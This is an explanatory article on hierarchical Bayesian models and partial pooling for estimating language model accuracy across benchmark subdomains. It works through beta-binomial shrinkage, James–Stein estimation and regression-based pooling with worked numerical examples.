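# Hierarchical Bayesian models with partial pooling for estimating language model accuracy

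## Why a language model's accuracy score is an estimate

A hierarchical Bayesian model is a statistical method for estimating many related quantities together, such as the survival rates of patients in several hospitals. For language models, the quantities are accuracies, such as how often a model answers correctly in Python programming or in contract law. Evaluators measure accuracy with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a way to mark each answer right or wrong. Some benchmarks have thousands of questions and others only a handful. In a hierarchical model, the accuracy estimates with little data draw on the results from the other benchmarks, which statisticians call partial pooling.

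The table below gives invented results for one language model. An item is one question or task, which the model gets right or wrong. Similar items make up a subdomain, often a single benchmark, and related subdomains make up a domain.

| Domain | Subdomain | Right | Items | Observed share | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | Short functions | 150 | 200 | 75.0% | 3.1 points |
| Coding | Long agent tasks | 4 | 10 | 40.0% | 15.5 points |
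| Reasoning | Reading comprehension | 2,640 | 3,000 | 88.0% | 0.6 points |
| Reasoning | Logic puzzles | 26 | 40 | 65.0% | 7.5 points |

Group sizes also vary widely in real evaluations. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) analysed one model's answers to 1,257 coding items and 6,768 reasoning items. Very small groups are common because running an agent (a model that uses tools over many steps) on a long task is expensive, often hundreds of dollars for a single task, according to the UK AI Security Institute's announcement of *HiBayES*. The eight agent benchmarks in *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) have between 45 and 307 tasks each, and dividing them by topic makes the groups smaller still. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) spreads 77 tasks over 13 domains, and two of its eight task types have three tasks or fewer.

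### The observed share and the accuracy behind it

The 40% in the table is the share of ten particular tasks that the model got right. A software team choosing a model cares about tasks of that kind in general, including the ones it will set next month. The model's accuracy on a subdomain, written θ, is the probability that it gets a randomly drawn item from that subdomain right. We can't observe θ, so we estimate it with the observed share.

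*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026), from the US standards agency NIST, makes the same distinction, using "benchmark accuracy" for accuracy on the fixed set of questions and "generalized accuracy" for accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. Two models can clearly differ in benchmark accuracy even when the evidence that they differ in generalized accuracy is weak. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) connects the two by assuming that the benchmark's questions were drawn at random from an infinite, unseen population. This is an idealisation, since question writers do not sample this way, but without some similar assumption a score on ten tasks implies nothing about performance on an eleventh.

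Suppose, then, that the N items of a subdomain are independent draws and that the model answers each once. The number of right answers, C, follows a binomial distribution:

P(C = c) = (N choose c) · θ^c · (1−θ)^(N−c)

Repeat the exercise with fresh items and C/N will scatter around θ. The scatter is sampling error. Its typical size is √(θ(1−θ)/N), and since θ is unknown, evaluators put the observed share p in its place and get the standard error √(p(1−p)/n), where n is the number of items. For the agent tasks that is √(0.4 × 0.6/10), or 15.5 percentage points. For the 200 short functions it is 3.1 points and for the 3,000 reading items 0.6. Precision grows only with the square root of n, so at equal accuracy a subdomain with 300 times as many items has a standard error about 17 times smaller. (Items that share a passage or a code base are not independent draws, and they call for a clustered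 standard error instead.)

A model that always gives the same answer to the same question still has sampling error in its accuracy score, because a different set of questions could have produced a different score. Miller separates two sources of variance: which questions happen to be in the benchmark, and the model's inconsistency on a given question. In one worked example, the model's chance of success varies evenly from 0 to 1 across questions. The choice of questions then contributes a variance of 1/12 per item, and inconsistency contributes 1/6. Asking every question many times can remove the variance from inconsistency, which is two thirds of the total. The remaining third shrinks only with more questions.

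The usual 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the observed share. For reading comprehension this gives 86.8% to 89.2%, which is reasonable. For the agent tasks it gives about 10% to 70%, and the method begins to fail because it relies on the central limit theorem, which applies to large samples. If the model had solved all ten tasks, p(1−p) would be zero and the interval would have no width, even though ten successes don't prove that the model can never fail. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated thousands of small benchmarks with known accuracies and counted how often such intervals contained the true accuracy. At 100 items, the nominal 95% intervals did so 92.5% of the time. Simple Bayesian intervals came much closer to their stated level. The simulation drew its accuracies from the same distribution that the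 Bayesian method assumed, which gave that method an advantage, but the Wilson interval, an older formula that uses no prior, also did well.

### From a prior to a posterior

Bayesian statistics describes uncertainty about θ with a probability distribution. The prior is that distribution before the data come in and the posterior is the distribution afterwards. For right-or-wrong data the convenient prior is the beta distribution, Beta(α, β), whose density is proportional to θ^(α−1) · (1−θ)^(β−1) and whose mean is α/(α+β). The probability of seeing C right answers out of N is proportional to θ^C · (1−θ)^(N−C). Bayes' theorem multiplies the two expressions, and the exponents simply add:

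Beta(α, β), after C right out of N, becomes Beta(α+C, β+N−C).

The prior Beta(1, 1) treats every accuracy from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After four correct answers out of ten, the posterior is Beta(5, 7), with a mean of 41.7% and a central 95% interval from 17% to 69%. Given the prior and the data, θ lies inside this credible interval with 95% probability, which is what people usually want an interval to mean. A 95% confidence interval instead comes from a procedure whose intervals would contain the true value in 95% of repeated samples. Ten correct answers out of ten give Beta(11, 1) and a credible interval from about 72% to 99.8%, instead of the zero-width interval.

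An analyst who expects an accuracy near 80% might choose a more informative prior, such as Beta(8, 2). After the ten agent tasks, this becomes Beta(12, 8), whose mean is 60%, halfway between the analyst's 80% and the observed 40%. The prior has the same effect as ten imaginary items, with α = 8 answered right and β = 2 answered wrong. Their total, α+β, is the prior strength ν. (The case study on pooling from Stan, a programming language for Bayesian models, subtracts two from this total because it treats Beta(1, 1) as no data.) The same prior has little effect on the reading comprehension estimate, which is based on 3,000 real items, and the mean stays at 88.0%.

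So the prior matters most where there is little data, and an analyst who chose 80% arbitrarily has moved the agent score by 20 points. The model's results in the other subdomains are a more defensible source for the prior.

### No pooling, complete pooling and partial pooling

No pooling means estimating each subdomain's accuracy only from its own items, as in the table's observed shares. Each estimate is right on average, but the estimates are too spread out because sampling error adds to any true differences. If twenty subdomains of ten items each all had a true accuracy of 70%, there would be a 62% chance that at least one showed 40% or less, and a 96% chance that at least one showed 90% or more. A leaderboard of these results would appear to show strengths and weaknesses that do not exist.

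The Stan case study shows the effect in the batting records of 18 baseball players from the 1970 season. The players got hits in 16% to 40% of their first 45 at-bats (turns at batting), and in 20% to 35% of their at-bats over the rest of the season. The four players with the best starts all declined and the three with the worst all improved, as one would expect if part of each early record was luck.

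Complete pooling, at the other extreme, gives every subdomain the same accuracy. The table has 2,820 right answers out of 3,250, so the estimate for every subdomain is 86.8%, with a standard error of 0.6 points. This estimate is precise but almost certainly wrong for the agent tasks, because most of the answers come from the large subdomain. A model with a true accuracy of 86.8% would solve four or fewer of ten tasks less than once in a thousand tries. *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation*, which compares four methods on question-answering and agent benchmarks, reports that methods that ignore the grouping of items give biased estimates and can suggest differences between models that are not real.

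Partial pooling estimates the subdomains jointly, so that each estimate is a compromise between its own data and what the other subdomains suggest. A hierarchical model, also called a multilevel model, does this by treating the accuracies as draws from a shared distribution and estimating that distribution too. In its beta-binomial form, for subdomains j = 1, 2, 3 and so on:

- C_j ~ Binomial(N_j, θ_j)
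- θ_j ~ Beta(μν, (1−μ)ν)
- μ and ν ~ a hyperprior

The symbol ~ means "has the distribution". The first line is the sampling error from before. The second replaces the analyst's hand-picked prior with a shared one that has mean μ and strength ν. The third is the hyperprior, a usually vague prior on μ and ν. When the subdomains with plenty of items have similar accuracies, the estimate of ν is large, and the estimates for small subdomains move a long way toward the mean. When those accuracies differ widely, the estimate of ν is small, and each subdomain's estimate stays close to its own score. Statisticians call this movement shrinkage, and the next section derives its exact size.

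Many papers describe the shared distribution by its spread instead of its strength. The between-group standard deviation, τ, measures how far the true accuracies lie from their mean. In the beta model it equals √(μ(1−μ)/(ν+1)), so a large ν goes with a small τ. At τ = 0 the hierarchical model becomes complete pooling. On an unbounded scale, such as the logit, log(p/(1−p)), the model approaches no pooling as τ goes to infinity.

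*Hierarchical (Multilevel) Models*, from the University of Toronto, uses a standard teaching example with group sizes as uneven as those in the table. The example has 919 measurements of radon, a radioactive gas, from 85 Minnesota counties, with 1 to 116 measurements per county. On a logarithmic scale, the average of all measurements is 1.22, and the average of the two from Lac Qui Parle county is 2.60. Partial pooling gives an estimate of 1.61 for Lac Qui Parle, much closer to the overall average than to the county's own. Anoka county has 52 measurements, so its estimate barely changes.

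Partial pooling depends on learning the spread between groups from the data, and a few groups carry little information about it. Even with 18 baseball players, the 80% credible interval for the prior strength in Stan's analysis ran from about 25 to more than 200, and a second version of the model was also consistent with all the players being equally good. With only four subdomains, the spread would be even less certain, and its estimate would depend heavily on the hyperprior.

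### When is it fair to pool?

The second line of the model gives every subdomain the same prior, which is justified if the subdomains are exchangeable. Groups are exchangeable if, before seeing the data, the analyst knows nothing that distinguishes them, so swapping their labels would not change any expectation. Their accuracies need not be equal or, from the analyst's point of view, independent. Partial pooling relies on their dependence through the shared mean μ. High scores in three subdomains raise the estimate of μ, and with it the expected accuracy in the fourth.

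The subdomains in the table are not exchangeable as they stand, because most evaluators would expect long agent tasks to be harder than reading comprehension before seeing any answers. A model that pulls the agent score toward a common mean does not use that expectation. *Understanding exchangeability in statistical modeling* (2022), a post on a statistics blog hosted by Columbia University, recommends including such knowledge in the model as a group-level predictor. The shared distribution then has different means for long and short tasks, for example, and exchangeability needs to hold only for the variation the predictor does not explain. If the analyst suspects that some groups resemble each other but does not know which, the post suggests a mixture model, which allows for several clusters of groups.

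### What goes into an overall score

People also want one number for the whole model. An overall score is a weighted average of the subdomain accuracies, and it depends heavily on the weights. The examples below apply three sets of weights to the observed shares. Each set lists the weights for short functions, agent tasks, reading comprehension and logic puzzles, in that order.

| What sets the weights | Weights | Overall score | Standard error |
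|---|---|---|---|
| Number of items | 6.2%, 0.3%, 92.3%, 1.2% | 86.8% | 0.6 points |
| Subdomains, equally | 25% each | 67.0% | 4.4 points |
| Use by an imagined software team | 30%, 60%, 5%, 5% | 54.2% | 9.3 points |

The first row is the number of right answers divided by the total number of items, so it depends on how many questions each benchmark contains. Luettgau and colleagues point to this problem in their own data, where reasoning items outnumber coding items by more than five to one and pull the plain average up toward the reasoning score. Their hierarchical model places the overall estimate midway between the two domains, which they call the intuitive result. This removes the effect of benchmark size, but it is also a choice of weights, because it treats coding and reasoning as equally important.

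*A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) weights each kind of input by its relative frequency in actual use. The paper calls these frequencies an operational profile, a term from software engineering. A program or language model can be reliable for one group of users and unreliable for another. Estimating a profile requires separate data, and the paper cites OpenAI's study of how different groups use ChatGPT as the fullest source so far.

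The standard errors in the last column are calculated as √(Σ w_j² · SE_j²), where w_j is the weight of subdomain j and SE_j is its standard error. This formula assumes that sampling errors in different subdomains are independent. The standard errors rise as the weights shift toward the software team's needs. In the bottom row, the ten agent tasks account for about 99% of the variance, so another 3,000 reading items would barely improve the precision of the team's score.

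## How partial pooling adjusts a score

The ten agent tasks cause nearly all the uncertainty in the software team's score. Partial pooling can reduce that uncertainty without new tasks. How far it should move the agent score depends on the variance of that score across fresh sets of items and the variance of true accuracy across subdomains.

### The weight on a subdomain's own score

Let y be the observed share in a subdomain and θ its true accuracy. Over repeated sets of items, y scatters around θ with sampling variance s², the square of the standard error. Across subdomains, θ scatters around the group mean μ with variance τ². Suppose for now that an analyst knows μ, τ² and s², and estimates θ with a weighted average:

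estimate = w·y + (1−w)·μ

The error of this estimate is w(y−θ) + (1−w)(μ−θ). The first part is sampling error and the second is the subdomain's real distance from the mean. The two parts are independent and average out to zero, so the expected squared error is w²s² + (1−w)²τ². A larger w increases the first term and reduces the second. The sum is smallest where w·s² = (1−w)·τ², which gives

w = τ²/(τ² + s²)

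and an expected squared error of w·s², compared with s² for the raw score. If y and θ both follow normal distributions, Bayes' theorem leads to the same place. Stern (2019), in *Bayesian Statistical Analysis (Part 2)*, derives a normal posterior with this weighted average as its mean and, after some rearranging, w·s² as its variance.

Take τ = 10 points. A score with a standard error of 3 points has w = 100/109, so it keeps 92% of its distance from the mean. A score with a standard error of 15 points keeps only 31%, and its uncertainty falls from 15 points to about 8. (Many papers use the letter B for one of the two weights, but they disagree about which. In the textbook chapter *Empirical Bayes and the James–Stein Estimator*, B is the weight on the group's own score. In the online tutorial *Hierarchical Bayes*, it is the weight on the mean.)

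### The same adjustment for right-or-wrong answers

Under a beta prior with mean μ and strength ν, the posterior mean after C right answers out of N is

estimate = (C + μν)/(N + ν)

This is again a weighted average of the observed share and μ, with weight w = N/(N+ν) on the observed share. It matches the normal formula exactly if s² is the sampling variance averaged over the prior, which is μ(1−μ)ν/((ν+1)N). Since τ² is μ(1−μ)/(ν+1), the ratio s²/τ² is ν/N.

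Suppose μ = 0.6 and ν = 20, so the prior counts as 20 imaginary items, 12 of them answered correctly. A model answers 8 of 10 items correctly in one subdomain and 150 of 200 in another.

- Small subdomain: (8 + 12)/(10 + 20) = 0.667, down from 0.80
- Large subdomain: (150 + 12)/(200 + 20) = 0.736, down from 0.75

The small subdomain had the higher score but now has the lower estimate, because its ten items are weak evidence of an accuracy well above 60%, while the large subdomain's 200 items are strong evidence of an accuracy near 75%. Under this prior, the probability that the large subdomain has the higher accuracy is roughly three in four.

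Such reversals occur only when sampling variances are unequal. If they are equal, pooling moves every estimate by the same fraction, so the order doesn't change. Efron and Morris (1975), in *Data Analysis Using Stein's Estimator and its Generalizations*, found a large reversal in data on toxoplasmosis, a parasitic infection, from 36 cities in El Salvador. The top-ranked city had 29% more infections than its age structure predicted, with a standard error of 30 percentage points. The second had 21% more, with a standard error of 4 points. After pooling, the estimates were 3.5% and 19%.

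The beta-binomial formula also handles a perfect score better. With ten tasks solved out of ten, the estimated standard error is zero, so the normal formula gives w = 1 and no pooling. The beta-binomial estimate is (10 + 12)/30, or 73%.

### Learning the spread between subdomains

In practice nobody knows τ, but the scores carry information about it. An observed score differs from μ for two reasons, the subdomain's real distance from the mean and its sampling error, and their variances add up:

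variance of the scores = τ² + average s²

Subtracting the average sampling variance from the observed variance gives a moment estimate of τ². *Hierarchical Bayes* sets this estimate to zero if it is negative.

The four subdomains of the opening example have observed shares of 0.75, 0.40, 0.88 and 0.65.

1. Their average is 0.67, and the squared distances from it add up to 0.1238. Dividing by three, one less than the number of subdomains, gives a variance of 0.0413.
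2. The sampling variances, p(1−p)/n, are 0.0009, 0.0240, 0.00004 and 0.0057. Their average is 0.0077.
3. The difference is 0.0336, so the estimate of τ is 0.183, or about 18 points.

The mean also has to be estimated. Stern's formula averages the scores with weights proportional to 1/(τ² + s²), so noisier scores count for less. Here it gives a mean of 70.3%.

| Subdomain | Items | Observed share | Weight on own score | Pooled estimate |
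|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short functions | 200 | 75.0% | 0.97 | 74.9% |
| Long agent tasks | 10 | 40.0% | 0.58 | 52.6% |
| Reading comprehension | 3,000 | 88.0% | 0.999 | 88.0% |
| Logic puzzles | 40 | 65.0% | 0.86 | 65.8% |

Only the agent score changes much. But with so few subdomains, one or two answers can change the result considerably. If the model had solved six agent tasks instead of four, the estimate of τ would have dropped from 18 points to 9, and the weight on the agent score would have dropped from 0.58 to 0.24.

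If the scores vary no more than sampling error alone would produce, the moment estimate of τ is zero and every subdomain gets the same pooled accuracy. The subdomains may still differ in difficulty, because sampling error can easily hide a real spread of several points when the subdomains are small.

### Using one value of τ or averaging over many

The calculation above is an example of empirical Bayes, which estimates μ and τ from the data and then treats them as known. Full Bayes puts a hyperprior on μ and τ and accounts for their uncertainty. Stern describes a simulation that draws τ from its posterior, then μ given τ, then every θ given both, and repeats this many times. The estimate for a subdomain is the mean of its θ draws, which averages over all plausible values of τ.

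With the mean held at 70.3%, the estimate for the agent tasks would be 63% if τ were 9 points and 46% if τ were 30 points. Empirical Bayes reports only the estimate for τ = 18. The full posterior variance is the average of w·s² over the plausible values of τ and μ, plus the variance of the estimate as τ and μ change. Empirical Bayes leaves out the second term, so in Stern's words it "underestimates the uncertainty".

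*Empirical Bayes and the James–Stein Estimator* gives an approximate correction when τ is the only unknown. For a group z standard errors from the mean, with N other groups to learn from, the interval should be wider than the plug-in interval by a factor of

√(1 + 2z²(1−w)²/((N−2)w))

The chapter suggests N = 17 and w = 0.21 for the 18 baseball players. With these values, the interval should be about 60% wider for a player whose early record lies two standard errors from the mean, and unchanged for a player exactly at the mean. The plug-in method is therefore most overconfident about unusual groups. The chapter also derives the corrected variance from a fully Bayesian calculation with a flat prior on τ² + s². It calls this prior impossible because it allows the total variance to be smaller than the sampling variance.

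Intervals that include this uncertainty can still be shorter than unpooled ones. Morris derived such intervals from an uninformative prior in *Interval estimation for empirical bayes generalizations of Stein's estimator* and tried them on one application, where they were 37% shorter than unpooled ones and contained the true values more often than their stated level.

A weakness of full Bayes is that its estimates depend on the shape of the shared distribution and, especially with few groups, on the hyperprior. For example, Stan's two hierarchical models of the baseball data give different estimates for Roberto Clemente, who had hits in 40% of his first 45 at-bats. The model with a beta distribution estimates his ability at 32%, with an 80% interval from 26% to 39%. The model with a normal distribution on the logit scale estimates it at 29%, with an 80% interval from 25% to 35%.

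When there are dozens of subdomains with plenty of items, the plausible values of τ lie close together, so the two methods nearly agree. Full Bayes is safer when there are only four subdomains.

### Lower total error, whatever the true accuracies

So far the case for pooling has rested on a model in which the true accuracies come from a shared distribution. A famous theorem removes that assumption. Stein (1956), in *Inadmissibility of the Usual Estimator for the Mean of a Multivariate Normal* *Distribution*, showed that when someone estimates three or more normal means at once, the separate observed averages are not the best available estimates. In 1961 James and Stein, in *Estimation with Quadratic Loss*, gave an explicit rule that beats them. For k observations y₁ to y_k, each with sampling variance 1, the rule multiplies every observation by

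1 − (k−2)/Σy²

which pulls them all toward zero. Any other fixed point will do, as long as the analyst chooses it before seeing the data. For k of at least three, the expected total squared error is lower than that of the raw observations for every possible set of true means. With one or two means, no rule can do this.

The rule is the earlier weighted average with an estimate in place of the unknown variance. In the normal model with s² = 1, the weight on the mean is 1/(τ²+1), and (k−2)/Σy² is an unbiased estimate of that weight. Efron and Morris developed this interpretation. To pull the observations toward their own average instead of a fixed point, the analyst replaces k−2 with k−3 and Σy² with the sum of squared deviations from the average. The theorem then holds only for four or more groups.

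The improvement can be large or negligible. With ten groups, the raw observations have a total expected squared error of 10. If all ten true means equal the chosen point, the James–Stein error is 2. If they typically lie one standard error away, it is at most 6.4. At ten standard errors, the upper bound given by Efron and Morris is 9.94. Pooling unrelated quantities therefore does not increase the total expected error, but it helps little unless the analyst has picked a point near the true means or the groups are similar.

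An analyst can estimate the common mean or fix it in advance. *On Quantification of Borrowing of Information in Hierarchical Bayesian Models* (Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Pati, 2025) compares the two, averaging the error over a distribution of true means. Estimating the common mean gave lower error unless the true means were nearly uncorrelated, with a correlation below about 1/k for k groups. A positive correlation here means that the groups tend to lie on the same side of the fixed value, as happens when the analyst guesses the centre wrongly.

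Efron and Morris also showed that the gain was practical. They predicted the 18 players' batting averages for the rest of the season from their first 45 at-bats, after transforming the averages to make their sampling variances nearly equal. The raw averages had a total squared error of 17.56. The Stein estimates, which moved each player's average 79% of the way to the mean, had an error of 5.01 and were closer than the raw averages to the later record for 15 of the 18 players. In the toxoplasmosis data, where the true rates are unknown, they calculated that the raw rates had roughly two to seven times the expected error of the pooled rates over the likely range of τ. They say they chose examples where they expected the method to do well.

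The simple James–Stein rule requires equal sampling variances, which for accuracies means roughly equal numbers of items. Benchmarks seldom meet that condition. The justification for formulas that weight each subdomain differently depends more on the assumption that the subdomains' true accuracies come from a shared distribution.

Total squared error also counts every subdomain equally, but a user may care about some more than others. The theorem allows one estimate to get worse as long as the others together improve by more. A team that plans to use a model only for long agent tasks gains nothing from better estimates of the model's reading comprehension.

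### When pooling makes one estimate worse

Suppose that μ and τ are known and that one subdomain's true accuracy lies a distance d from the mean. Over repeated sets of items, the raw score has an expected squared error of s². The pooled estimate has less sampling error but a systematic pull toward the mean, so its expected squared error is

w²s² + (1−w)²d²

Pooling helps this subdomain if that sum is less than s², which is to say if (1−w)²d² < (1−w²)s². Dividing both sides by (1−w)² leaves d² < s²(1+w)/(1−w). Since w = τ²/(τ²+s²), the ratio (1+w)/(1−w) equals (2τ²+s²)/s², and the condition becomes

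d² < 2τ² + s²

If the true accuracies follow a normal distribution with standard deviation τ, at least 84% of subdomains meet the condition, because that many lie within √2·τ of the mean. The share rises to 92% when s equals τ. Pooling worsens the estimates for the remaining subdomains, which are the farthest from the mean.

With the earlier prior of μ = 0.6 and ν = 20, τ is about 11 points. The typical standard error for ten items is 15 points, so the limit on d is about 21 points. Pooling therefore makes the estimate less accurate for a ten-item subdomain whose true accuracy is below about 39%. Suppose the true accuracy is 20%. The model gets two of ten items right on average, which gives a pooled estimate of (2 + 12)/30, or 47%. Pooling raises the typical error (the square root of the expected squared error) from 13 points to 27. A reader of the pooled scores would think the model was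 mediocre at tasks it fails four times out of five. The average pooled estimate approaches the true accuracy slowly as items are added, falling to 27% with 100 items and 24% with 200.

In a simulation in *Empirical Bayes and the James–Stein Estimator*, nine of ten true values lie between −0.81 and 1.89 and the tenth is 4. Over 1,000 runs, the James–Stein rule cut the total squared error from 10.12 to 8.13. It raised the squared error for the tenth value from 1.08 to 2.04 but reduced it for each of the other nine. According to Efron and Morris, the error for a single group can reach about k/4 times the raw error, where k is the number of groups.

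The distortion also affects overall scores. With the pooled estimates in the table above, the software team's score rises from 54.2% to 61.7%. If the model really is weak at long agent tasks, with a true accuracy of 40%, pooling has hidden much of that weakness from the users it affects most.

A small sample cannot show whether a model is weak in a subdomain or was unlucky. A model with a true accuracy of 60% solves four or fewer of ten tasks about one time in six. The baseball data include both a player with untypical ability and one with an unlucky start. Clemente, known from earlier seasons to be an exceptional hitter, averaged 0.346 over the rest of the season. His raw figure of 0.400 was too high and the Stein estimate of 0.290 was too low, by almost the same amount. Thurman Munson started at 0.178 and went on to hit 0.316, so pulling his estimate toward the mean, to 0.244, clearly improved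 it. Their first 45 at-bats alone did not show which of them had the untypical ability.

### Protecting unusual subdomains

*Hierarchical Bayes* recommends replacing the normal distribution of group means with a Student-t distribution, whose heavier tails make extreme groups more probable. With a normal distribution, the pull toward the mean grows in proportion to a score's distance from it, whereas with a Student-t distribution the pull levels off and then fades, so a score many standard errors away barely moves. This works well for an outlying subdomain with hundreds of items, but it helps much less with the agent tasks, whose score is only about two standard errors from the mean.

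Efron and Morris's remedy is to limit how far an estimate may move from the raw score. In the baseball data, one version of the limit reduces the worst-case error for a single player from 4.6 times the raw error to 1.5 times and keeps 80% of the reduction in total error. *Empirical Bayes and the James–Stein Estimator* caps the move at one standard error, which gives Clemente 0.334 instead of 0.294 and loses only about 10% of the advantage of pooling. Small subdomains again get the least protection, because their standard errors are large. The agent score moved by 12.6 points, less than its standard error of 15.5, so this cap would have had no effect.

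Another approach is to pool only within groups of similar subdomains. Efron and Morris tried this on a computer simulation of a statistical test's false alarm rate at 17 sample sizes. In theory, the rate approaches 5% as samples grow, so they separated the smaller sample sizes from the larger ones and shrank each group's estimates toward 5% by its own amount. One common rule cut the total error of the raw estimates from 18.9 to 10.2, and separate rules for the two groups cut it only slightly further, to 9.9. Shrinking more strongly within the two groups reduced it to 8.9.

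Splitting also leaves fewer groups for estimating each mean and each τ. In the running example, pooling coding and reasoning separately would leave two subdomains in each. It would also pull the agent tasks' score toward the short functions' score of 75%, which is higher than the common mean. Grouping by task length would make more sense, but then the agent tasks would have nothing to pool with. A group-level predictor keeps all the subdomains in one model and shrinks each score toward a prediction instead of a common mean.

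The easiest protection is to print the raw score and the number of items beside the pooled estimate, as in the table above. A reader who sees "4 of 10" next to 52.6% can tell that the other subdomains raised the estimate by almost 13 points, and can decide whether those subdomains are a fair guide to agent tasks. If a decision depends on the agent subdomain alone, the evaluator should run more of its tasks. With 50 tasks, the same success rate and the same τ, the weight on the raw agent score would rise from 0.58 to 0.88.

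## Pooling small topics toward a regression prediction

Partial pooling raised the agent tasks' score from 40% to 52.6% by pulling it toward a common mean of 70.3%, which comes mostly from shorter tasks. Evaluators often have information that gives a better target. For example, if earlier models did badly on the same ten tasks, a regression on their scores might predict an accuracy of 45%.

Survey statisticians have long worked this way when a survey reached only a few people in each place, a problem they call small area estimation. According to *Reconciliation of Bayes and empirical Bayes interval estimation* (2025), Fay and Herriot proposed the standard model in 1979 to estimate income per head in small places, with housing data and tax records as extra information. Applied to accuracies, the Fay–Herriot model is

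- y_j ~ Normal(θ_j, s_j²)
- θ_j ~ Normal(f(x_j), τ²)

Here x_j stands for the features of subdomain j, meaning anything the evaluator knows about it apart from its own score. The function f is a regression that all subdomains share, and in the original model it is linear. The estimate is the same weighted average as before, with the prediction in place of the common mean:

estimate = w·y + (1−w)·f(x), where w = τ²/(τ² + s²)

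In this model, τ measures how far the true accuracies typically lie from their predictions. When the regression predicts well, τ is small, and the estimate moves most of the way from the topic's own score to the prediction. Suppose the regression that predicts 45% for the agent tasks typically misses by 8 points. The weight on the tasks' own score then falls from 0.58 to 0.21, and the estimate is 43.9%. Its typical error is about 7 points, compared with about 12 when pooling toward the common mean.

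### Combining a topic's score with a prediction

*Precise Model Benchmarking with Only a Few Observations* (Fogliato, Akpinar and colleagues, 2024) applied this idea to language models and let f be any regression, linear or not. Most of its subdomains are topics within one dataset, such as running or high jump in the multiple-choice test HellaSwag. The method has five steps.

1. Direct estimate: take the observed share of right answers for each model on each topic.
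2. Regression estimate: predict each of these scores from features. Fogliato and colleagues used XGBoost, which adds up many small decision trees. They split the model–topic pairs into two halves, fitted the regression on one half and predicted the other, then swapped. A score therefore never helps to train its own prediction.
3. Residual variance: estimate τ² by the same subtraction as before, averaging (y − f(x))² − s² over the pairs.
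4. Combination: calculate w for each pair and take the weighted average.
5. Confidence interval: report the estimate ± c·w·s. The product w·s covers only the sampling error in the topic's own score. Shrinkage also adds bias, so c is larger than the usual 1.96. Its size depends on s²/τ² and on how often true accuracies lie unusually far from their predictions.

These intervals do not require those distances to follow a normal distribution. However, they reach 95% coverage only on average across topics, so coverage for an unusual topic can be much lower.

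Fogliato and colleagues tested the method on twelve multiple-choice datasets with four small open models: Mistral 7B, Gemma 2B, Phi-3 Mini and OpenLLaMA 3B. Eight datasets, including MMLU and MedMCQA, came with categories, and the team grouped the questions in the other four by similarity of text. They drew small samples in proportion to topic size, with at least ten questions from the smallest topic that had 50 or more. They repeated this 1,000 times and treated the score on the full dataset as the true accuracy. On average, the combined estimate had 30% less squared error than the raw score and 20% less than the regression alone.

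In a second experiment, every topic had the same number of items. The table gives the typical squared error across datasets, with the raw score's error set to 1.

| Items per topic | Regression alone | Combined estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| 20 | 1.03 | 0.84 |
| 50 | 1.52 | 0.86 |

The regression is more accurate than the raw score at ten items and much less accurate at 50, because more items reduce the raw score's sampling error but do little to reduce the regression's bias. The combined estimate is more accurate than either at every size.

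The combined intervals were about 20% narrower than the raw ones. Most contained the true value at least 90% of the time, whereas the raw intervals achieved their stated 95% coverage, so some of the narrowing probably reduced coverage.

### Which features help

Fogliato and colleagues gave the regression four kinds of feature: the model's identity, its average confidence in its answers, the task, and text embeddings. An embedding represents a text as a list of numbers, with similar numbers for texts that have similar meanings. In principle, a regression can use embeddings to predict that a model weak at one sport will be weak at another. But when the team removed one kind of feature at a time, only removing the model's identity or its confidence made much difference. The predictions varied between models but were nearly the same across tasks for any one model.

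The 2024 gains therefore came largely from pulling each topic's estimate toward a value near the model's own average. Fogliato and colleagues expected the James–Stein rule to perform similarly when the regression's predictions are this uniform. Their results are good evidence for partial pooling but provide little evidence about the value of topic features.

Kawano, Li and Parker (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*, tested features more directly. They had the results of Microsoft's phi-4 on all 9,324 questions from five benchmarks, divided into 34 task types. In each of 100 runs, they drew 10% of the questions at random, about 27 per task type, and estimated phi-4's accuracy on the full set. Their best feature was historical difficulty, the share of about 2,200 earlier models that answered a question correctly. They also tried the answers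 of two models as features, a mathematics specialist and a small generalist.

| Target for each task type's score | Typical error | Cut in squared error |
|---|---|---|
| None (raw score) | 8.19 points | – |
| One common mean | 8.04 points | 4% |
| Mean adjusted for the benchmark | 7.81 points | 9% |
| Prediction from the mathematics specialist | 7.76 points | 10% |
| Prediction from the small generalist | 7.24 points | 22% |
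| Prediction from historical difficulty | 6.75 points | 32% |
| Historical difficulty and benchmark | 6.52 points | 37% |

Pooling toward a common mean barely helped here, probably because the task types range from following formatting instructions to graduate-level science, so their true accuracies differ by far more than sampling error. Topics within one dataset are usually more alike. Pooling toward a prediction based on even a coarse question type, here the benchmark a task belongs to, worked better than pooling toward the common mean.

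The two single models show that a feature must track how accuracy varies between topics. Their answers to individual questions correlated about equally with phi-4's (0.31 and 0.33), but the generalist reduced the squared error twice as much. The specialist did well on mathematics and badly on following instructions, so its averages were a poor guide to phi-4's strengths. A feature can also track group averages much better than individual responses. In a second dataset, Kawano and colleagues had a language model predict how users would rate chatbot replies. Its predictions correlated only 0.40 with individual ratings but 0.93 with the average ratings of the 63 groups.

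Historical difficulty is also useful within a task type. If the sampled questions are easier than the rest, the raw score is probably too high, and Kawano and colleagues corrected for this before pooling. The correction and the benchmark groups together reduced the typical error to 5.94 points, with squared error 47% lower than the raw score's. The 95% intervals from all their methods contained the true accuracy 93% to 95% of the time. However, they were estimating accuracy on a fixed set of questions, which NIST calls benchmark accuracy, and accuracy on new questions would still be uncertain even if the difficulty of every existing question were known.

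A regression also needs enough subdomains. In two of Fogliato and colleagues' additional tests, which used tables of personal records with fewer than ten distinct groups, the combined estimate did worse than the regression alone. The running example has only four subdomains, and fitting a straight line to their scores uses two of the four degrees of freedom, which leaves almost no information for estimating τ. An evaluator with so few subdomains would have to take the regression from earlier evaluations.

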